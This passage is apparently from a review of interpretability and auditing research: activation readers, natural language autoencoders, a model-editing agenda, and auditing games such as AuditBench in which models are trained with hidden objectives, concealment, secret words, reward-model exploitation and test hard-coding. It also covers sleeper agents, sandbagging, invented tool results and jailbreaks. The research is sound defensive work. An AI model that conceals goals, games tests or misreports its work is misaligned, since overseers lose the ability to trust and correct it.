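The team repeated the biography test with 100 invented people. They had trained each oracle only on the original model, so the oracle could not have learned the biographies itself. The oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles evidently get some information that isn't in the text, but it is hard to tell how good these scores are. Linear probes scored only 25% on a related dataset. The fine-tuned models' own accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly,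 but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

The oracles also did well in contests (covered in the next section) to uncover secrets planted in models. Their main weakness for an operator is that they often give wrong guesses without indicating uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to do so, so an operator has no confidence score on which to set an alarm threshold.

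### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

An Activation Oracle's answer comes with no record of what led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by splitting the reader in two. An encoder reduces each activation vector $a$ to a few concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder has to answer the question from those concepts alone:

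$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

The encoder scores every concept, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector that the decoder can use. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the team cuts web text into consecutive 16-token pieces. The target, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reads two pieces in a row, and the encoder compresses its activations on the second. The decoder has to predict the piece that follows. In the second stage, the team freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as their employment or marital status. An automated system labels the concepts, as with sparse autoencoder features.

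On two attributes left out of training, gender and age, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA reader that receives the complete activations. Restricting the decoder to 16 concepts reduced accuracy more on some harder tasks. Huang and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about before it had replied. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the 16-concept decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On another jailbreak, removing the restriction more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the harmful action. An operator may therefore have to choose between a more accurate answer and one that can be traced.

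Tracing is also hard because the encoder selects 16 concepts for each token, so the decoder can receive up to 800 concept activations for a 50-token prompt. The labels can be odd. In one example where the target took the user to be a man, the relevant concepts were labelled with the names Jeff and Luis.

Huang and colleagues used tracing to study why the model refuses harmful requests. Its stated reason is usually to protect the user. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that referred to legal contexts. The team regards this as independent support for the decoder's answers, since the labels come from a separate process. But the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be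 active on many kinds of prompts. Running 50 harmless requests would show whether the concept is related to refusing.

The second example is more convincing because an intervention supports its explanation, whereas the legal explanation rests only on an association. Llama often judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, as it would be if both were dates. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

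### From activation to text and back

A question-answering reader helps only if the user thinks of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic designed Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) to describe an activation without being asked a question. One model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text. The researchers can train the pair without knowing what an activation contains, because the reconstruction error measures how much the text left out.

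1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write such descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to go the other way.
2. The verbaliser then writes new descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor converts each into an estimate $\hat h(z)$.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with a small error $\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor on the same examples.

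The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The pair reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Between 20% and 40% of the variation is therefore missing from the reconstruction, and an operator can't tell whether it includes anything important.

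Some early runs that skipped the first step produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. However, Opus sees the text but not the activations, so its descriptions are guesses about what a model would be thinking. Their style persists to the end of training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the step introduces unknown biases.

### False descriptions that still help reconstruction

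A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but its sentences could still be false. The two models might, for example, develop a private code. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

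Invented content is a bigger problem. When another model checked the claims in each description against the text the target had read, a substantial share were false, and that share did not fall as training went on. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

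The reconstruction scores suggest why training doesn't remove such errors. Deleting true claims lowered the scores most, but deleting false claims related to the topic lowered them more than deleting unrelated false claims. Even the name of the wrong chronicle may help the reconstructor get close to the right activation. The team puts more trust in claims that recur at several positions in the text, because these were more often true. But they could check only claims about the text itself, and nobody can look up whether the model was "suspicious" or "planning to deceive".

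The team tested claims about the model's thinking by editing the verbaliser's descriptions and checking how the model's output changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the resulting lines were odd.

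The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common, and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit did not name the answer, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose it. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

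The researchers also tested whether NLAs can detect when a model suspects that it is being evaluated. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description expressed it. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when the team steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away, and more realistic prompts never raised it. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

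None of these experiments can show which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could draw conclusions that the target never represented. A linear probe has less capacity to do this. NLAs may also miss things that simpler methods can find, such as a hidden trigger that the model can't describe. They also take a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits before releasing models, but mainly to suggest hypotheses that researchers then check by other means.

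### Asking the model about itself

The simplest way to learn about a model's internal state is to ask the model, and there is some evidence that this can work. In 2025, Jack Lindsey added vectors for particular concepts to Claude Opus 4's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The model detected the added concept about 20% of the time. The same year, Belinda Li and colleagues found that a model trained to explain its own computations did so better than a different model trained to explain them. This advantage is called privileged access, and Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses. It is a good reason to build the reader from a copy of the target, but a weaker reason to trust what an ordinary model says about itself, because Li and colleagues trained their models for the task.

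Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They asked Llama for a prime number between the 9,950th and the 9,999th, which it had not memorised, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. LatentQA and the concept decoder revealed the hint much more often. The decoder did best with its concept restriction removed, so once again nobody could trace the best answers. The team also repeated Lindsey's experiment on Llama with the same 58 concepts, and the decoder named the added concept far more often than the model did. Llama 3.1 is a small model from 2024, and larger models may be better at describing themselves.

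Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two further reasons, both speculative, to use a reader rather than ask the model a follow-up question. When asked, the model can reread the whole conversation and notice things it missed at the time, whereas the verbaliser receives a single activation. A deceptive model might also lie, but the verbaliser may still be honest because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. The second reason needs testing, since the verbaliser begins as a copy of the model under suspicion.

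In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which a model acts like a teacher, working out what the user already understands and adapting its explanations over several turns of conversation. This might help people learn concepts that the model has and they lack, which a fixed set of feature labels can't do. But it requires a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model may be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method.

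### A doctor who asks why and orders a correction

All the interfaces so far are mainly for reading a model. Fazl Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026) proposes using them to change models as well. An expert who knows nothing about neural networks would ask why a model gave an answer, receive an explanation in the terms of their own field, and order a permanent correction. The paper reports no experiments, and Barez calls it "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system". Other researchers have tested some of the components, but no one has tested the complete procedure.

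The system would have three parts: the target, a reader trained in the style of LatentQA, and an agent. The agent, another language model, would translate the expert's requests into technical steps and choose the tools. Barez's example is a general practitioner who asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery.

1. **Explanation.** The doctor asks which biological factors the model considered. The reader examines the activations and answers that the decision depended mainly on the patient's cardiovascular condition and age, but that hair colour and body mass index also played a part.
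2. **Localisation.** The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter. The agent looks for the responsible components, for example with sparse autoencoders or by tracing circuits, and tests what they respond to. A component that seems to detect age might really detect medical risk, so the agent would compare a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.
3. **Edit.** The agent tries several ways of removing the influence, measures their side effects and recommends one for the doctor to approve. One option is to set "No" as the correct answer to "Is hair colour influencing the decision?" and adjust the target's weights until the reader gives it.
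4. **Check.** The reader examines the edited model on test cases. If it now answers "No", this counts as confirmation that the correction worked.

Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether experts like them. The edits are permanent so that later patients benefit too. Each correction also produces a written question and answer that developers could reuse to train other models.

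### When one reader drives the edit and checks it

The edit and the check can both depend on the same reader. If $\theta$ stands for the target's weights, $h_\theta(x)$ for its activations on patient file $x$, and $q$ for the question about hair colour, the edit reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_{\text{reader}}(\text{"No"} \mid h_\theta(x),\, q).$$

This training changes the target until the reader answers "No". Asking the same reader the same question afterwards mostly tests whether the training succeeded. Testing on new patient files can show that the "No" generalises, but not that hair colour has stopped affecting the recommendation.

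Suppose the model stores hair colour twice, as two coordinates $(c, c)$. The reader has learned to use only the first, and the layers that produce the surgery recommendation use only the second. The edit can lower the loss by setting the first coordinate to 0. The reader will then answer "No" for every patient, but the recommendations will stay the same. Real models can come close to this. In the earlier comparison of probes and steering, the direction that best detected a concept was never the best one for changing behaviour.

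Penalizing changes to the model's outputs, in order to limit side effects, could favour edits that don't fix the model's behaviour. If the penalty covers cases where hair colour used to matter, the best-scoring edit is one that produces the desired answer from the reader without changing any recommendation.

Using the same reader to guide edits and to check them also removes the protection that a second test normally gives. If 20% of edits fail and an independent test misses one failure in ten, 2% of all edits will be undetected failures. If every failed edit passes the reader's check, that figure is 20%.

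Barez argues that developers would know how far to trust the reader, because they know which properties they trained it to detect. That helps with questions like those in the training data. But the training answers come from what researchers put into the prompt, while the doctor wants to know what influenced the decision. If a patient's file mentions red hair, the model will probably represent it whether or not it affects the decision. The edit also changes the activations, so the reader's accuracy on the original model may no longer apply. Readers can tolerate some changes, since Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on fine-tuned copies of the models they were trained on, but those copies had not been trained to change the oracle's answers.

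### Checks that do not use the reader

After every edit, Barez would supplement the reader with separate tests of the model's behaviour on varied patients and a broad scan for damage to its other abilities. The agenda also includes checks for substitutes, since a model that no longer uses a patient's age might use their date of birth, and for whether the model's explanations still match its behaviour. Other tests would try to bring the old behaviour back with adversarial prompts or further training.

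A simple behavioural test can check whether hair colour affects the recommendation, without a reader. Testers copy each patient's file, change only the hair colour and see whether the recommendation changes. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs produce no changes, the true rate of changes is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for patients like those in the sample. This is much better evidence than the reader's "No". The reader would be useful for revealing that hair colour mattered, since the doctor might never have thought to test it.

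Many important corrections have no such test. A developer who wants to stop a model from concealing its reasons can't change one word in a file and compare the results. In these cases, developers would most need the reader and have little else to check it against. A second reader would offer some protection if it played no part in the edit, was trained on different data, and read other layers. But two readers built from the same target model could still miss the same things.

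The search for substitutes can find only those on the list of candidates. Date of birth is an obvious substitute for age, but a model could also infer age from a patient's first name or medical history. Barez accepts that networks are redundant and that no edit can guarantee complete removal. This is hard to reconcile with the agenda's claim that no prompt can restore a behaviour once the necessary components are gone. PISCES, one of the editing tools the agenda suggests, left enough behind for retraining to restore roughly half of the accuracy it had removed.

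A successful correction is also weaker evidence for the explanation than Barez assumes. Barez treats the outcome of an edit as ground truth, concluding that the system identified the right components if editing them fixes the problem. But Hase and colleagues found that ROME could change a fact at almost any layer, regardless of where tracing had located it. An edit can therefore succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong, and the doctor may go on to trust similar explanations in cases where the error matters.

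Permanent corrections can also interact. Barez describes a case in which two corrections each work alone but together create a new fault. If 20 experts each made 50 corrections to one model, the corrections would form almost 500,000 pairs, so testers could examine only a small sample.

Finally, the expert may be wrong. In another of the agenda's examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system reports that the model gave too little weight to the flight and so overlooked jet lag, and it can steer the model to correct this in similar cases. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, a medical emergency. Steering the model towards jet lag could therefore put later patients at greater risk, even if every test showed that the correction had taken effect.

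## Tests on models with planted faults

Researchers usually can't tell whether a reader's description of an ordinary model's internal state is right, or whether a search has missed something, because they have no known answers to check against. One solution is to train a fault into a model and ask other people or AI agents to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count successes and compare white-box tools with black-box ones on the same models.

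### From planting to scoring

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden fault and another group investigates it without knowing what the fault is. The best-known example comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model exploits errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran a version of the game with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It works like this:

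1. The developers add invented documents to the training text. These describe a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless taste for chocolate in recipes to a harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training teaches the model to act on 47 of these biases when it answers users, and to conceal that it is doing so.
3. Investigators receive the model and look for the cause of its odd behaviour.
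4. A grader compares their report with the known answer. Noticing the chocolate is not enough to win. The report has to establish that the model knows about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

Three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three teams had the model's weights and its training data, which included the documents used to plant the objective, while the fourth could only query the model. The game therefore can't show how much access to the weights helped on its own.

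Bricken and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with AI agents, and their results suggest that the invented documents mattered a great deal. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a sparse autoencoder may work here as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. An operator investigating a real fault may not have that text, and the fault may not come from a single set of documents.

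### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and an NLA on generic text only. Their investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the model's grades agreed with theirs on 22 reports.

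Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of investigations. Without the NLA, they found it in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its odd behaviors, applied the NLA across the response, and found descriptions that linked the behavior to known biases of reward models.

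This is the clearest gain from internal access in any of these studies, though the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The comparison also leaves out the high cost of training and running an NLA. If an agent without an NLA ran five independent investigations, each with a success rate just under 3%, it would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Someone would then have to pick out the correct report from the five, which is hard without the answer that a grader has.

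When agents could search all the training data, the NLA still raised their success rate, but the sparse autoencoder did not. When they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional study, they did well with search alone, and the NLA gave no further improvement. These agents outperformed those with access to all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from the later training stages and searched there first.

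Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had information that a real auditor would lack. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so they read activations there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have to try several layers and train a new NLA for each.

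### Secrets that a few words can extract

A hidden motive is hard to grade, so Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted simple facts. They trained three families of models:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
- One follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and refuses to reveal what the instruction says.
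- One answers questions as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

The auditor was a much smaller language model, and the team told it what kind of secret to look for. It had five guesses for the encoded instruction and one for the other secrets.

The best technique, prefilling, needed no access to the model's internals. The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This method, and a similar one in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into likely words, also helped the auditor in these two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that they helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret,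 so on many runs the activations may not contain it.

No method worked well when the auditors asked directly about the secret word, because training had suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language.

On ordinary requests, where the model has to use what it knows, the white-box information improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before the secret was planted, gave almost no benefit, which shows that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

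Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a newer kind of reader, have also been tested on secret-word models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve, made from four base models and three words. The NLAs had learned to describe only the base models, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The models never write the word, so an NLA can't copy it from nearby text, though it might guess it from the hints.

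Here too, the results depend heavily on which activations the auditor examines. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that descriptions mentioned the secret far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. For six of the words, an NLA did better with activations from an early layer than with those from the layer it had been trained on.

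### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with only one or three planted faults might happen to suit a particular tool. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need the right situation.

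The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that behaved this way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. The weaker method trained the model only on examples of successful concealment, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised examples of confession.

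The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write about 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, before submitting ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Prefilling made no difference when the agent had to think of its own openings. When a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the responses together, the success rate rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with simulating the user, and 58.0% with text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation.

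The five white-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On models with the weaker concealment training, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the behaviours were planted through documents, but made almost no difference when the behaviours were planted through conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

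Across the four kinds of model, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. Much of the loss comes from one tool, which steered the model towards honesty and lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The other four tools together added about 3 points on average. Part of the drop on the harder models may have occurred because the team tuned the tools' settings only on models with the weaker concealment training.

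### Good evidence that the agent could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They either gave the tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses, or counted how many outputs pointed towards the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it prefilled the model's responses, it often chose openings the model would have written anyway.

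Misleading results were another cause. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating them. The same happened with Petri, a black-box tool that runs a fixed set of test scenarios and summarises the conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

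In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue by returning features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Such a clue is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the answer, so a white-box tool can look convincing in a demonstration and still be of little use in an investigation.

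White-box tools sometimes helped. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder added, and 14 with Activation Oracles. However, two of the black-box tools that generated many inputs reached 15. On models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, while simulating the user worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the simulated users claimed to work at Anthropic and this gave the agent its clue.

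### What internal access added

| Test | Best black-box result | White-box result | Was the effort equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | 0 of 1 team | 3 of 3 teams | No, the winners also had the training data |
| Hidden objective, agent without training data (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Under 3% | 12% to 15% with an NLA | Same agent, but the NLA adds cost |
| Encoded instruction and user's gender, direct questions (Cywiński and colleagues) | Over 90% | Better than the transcript alone, worse than prefilling | Same auditor and number of guesses |
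| Secret word, direct questions (Cywiński and colleagues) | Little success | Little success | Same auditor and number of guesses |
| All 56 AuditBench models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 58.0% | About 35%, average of five tools | Same token limit for the agent |
| AuditBench, documents and weaker concealment | 86.6% | 46.9%, average of five tools | Same token limit for the agent |
| AuditBench, conversations and stronger concealment | At most 2.1 points above chat alone | 3.8 points below chat alone, average of five tools | Same token limit for the agent |

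The AuditBench rows compare the best black-box tool with an average, which exaggerates the difference. But Sheshadri and colleagues report that the black-box tools that generated many inputs outperformed the white-box tools even in the best case.

The two kinds of tool had an equal token limit but differed in other ways. The agent could give the input generator a hint and call it again, adjusting its search as it learned more. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the Activation Oracle returned readings from the same 50 general prompts every time. If a behaviour wasn't active on any of those prompts, these tools had little chance of detecting it. The NLA agent, by contrast, could first provoke an odd behaviour and then read the activations behind it. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about these particular tools but weaker evidence about what internal access could achieve.

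The agents in the two studies also had different tasks. An AuditBench agent had to name a behaviour, which it could often see in the model's answers, while the NLA agent had to explain why the behaviour occurred, which the answers alone rarely revealed. NLAs mainly helped connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. On this evidence, an auditor should search for faults with many varied prompts, then use white-box tools to investigate the faults found.

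### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on a narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who could infer the subject of such training by comparing a model's activations before and after it. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, and white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret word. They then added ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. A fault that developed gradually over months of training might be spread more widely through the model and be even harder to detect.

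The weak white-box results on AuditBench are even more discouraging if planted faults are too easy to see from inside. But planted faults may also be too easy to provoke from outside. The team checked that each AuditBench model showed its behaviour in scenarios designed to elicit it, and a second language model can write many similar scenarios. Varied prompts would be much less likely to expose the sleeper agents described earlier, which misbehave only when the prompt gives a certain year, whereas probes on their activations worked almost perfectly. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. AuditBench's ranking of tools may not apply to faults like these.

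Investigators in these games also know that there is something to find. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and a run can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The benchmark therefore measures how often an agent misses a fault but not how often it would report one in a sound model, and an operator needs both rates. Researchers could measure the second by adding untouched models to the set and letting agents report that they found nothing. But even the untouched Llama model has quirks, so they would have to decide which ones count as faults.

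A failed search is weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose a model has a fault with probability $p$, an audit finds existing faults with probability $s$, and it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability of a fault is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and $s$ is 58.0%, the success rate of the best AuditBench tool, a failed search lowers the probability of a fault to about 4.5%. If $s$ is 22.2%, the average success rate on the hardest group of models, the probability falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows $s$ for natural faults, so we can't do this calculation for a real audit.

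### Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

Bazzani and Mossing come closest to testing tools on unplanned behaviour. They looked for situations in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, behaves badly without special training. In one, the model can't complete an office task because a tool is broken. They kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't say so. NLA descriptions of the invented passage sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". But the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare versions of the NLA. They also did not compare the NLA with an auditor who only reads the transcript.

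A second test checks whether the NLA's description reveals why the model got a question wrong. The researchers showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had misled the model. A language model then judged from the NLA's description alone whether this had happened. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped.

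They connect this with a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several white-box techniques, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. That would limit how far an NLA can explain a fault's causes, despite its success in the hidden-objective game.

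In a third test, Qwen3-8B had to judge an author's age, an author's native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone. Any sufficiently capable reader of the transcript may therefore be able to learn some of what white-box tools appear to add.

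None of these tests shows whether success on planted faults predicts success on natural ones. Researchers could test this by collecting models with faults that developers had discovered by other means, together with the corrected versions. Agents would investigate both versions with the AuditBench tools, without knowing which was which. If the tools ranked in the same order as they did on AuditBench, a benchmark score would be a reasonable basis for choosing an auditing tool.

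## Studies of people who use explanations

The investigators in most of these tests were AI agents, and they sometimes drew the wrong conclusion despite having a good clue, as people can. A doctor who asks a model why it advised against surgery still has to decide whether to follow the advice. Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it makes the doctor more likely to reject bad advice without making them reject good advice.

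### What to measure

Researchers can use four measures to study how explanations affect people's judgement of AI outputs. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people recognise as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they flag by mistake. These two rates should be read together, because someone who rejects every output catches every error but also flags every correct output. The third measure is time, since an explanation that takes longer to check than the task takes to do saves no time. The fourth is over-reliance, the rate at which people accept wrong outputs. Where people can only accept or reject, this equals one minus the error detection rate.

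Barez proposes judging explanations by how well they help people detect problems, along with false alarms and speed. Many studies instead report trust and satisfaction, which are easier to measure but can rise while detection gets worse.

Comparing assisted people with unassisted ones is also a weak test, because assisted people could improve simply by agreeing more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

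### A completely transparent model

The studies in this part and the next are older and used much simpler systems than today's chatbots. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, so simple that the researchers could be certain its explanation was faithful. Some participants saw the whole formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

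The formula had an obvious weakness: it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, which had 2,000 participants, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not, even though those who saw a formula with only two features were the best at predicting the model's output.

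The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model to help them came closest to the sale price, and people who saw the model's formula did worse than those who saw only its prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. Participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who knew the formula guessed high and may then have stayed close to that guess. The participants were laypeople using one small model, so experts might do better. But an unfaithful explanation can't have caused the result.

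### Explanations of wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation.

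On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommendation scored 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

The averages hide a change in behaviour. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability $a$, the team's accuracy is

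$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,d,$$

where $r$ is people's accuracy when the AI is right and $d$ is their accuracy when it is wrong. With $a = 0.84$, a rise of one point in $r$ makes up for a fall of more than five points in $d$. A study that reports only $A$ could therefore miss a serious loss of oversight.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task, and the researchers think this taught them to rely on the AI less. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, which users outside an experiment rarely do.

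*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians against a faulty model. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

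| AI help | Change from the unassisted accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

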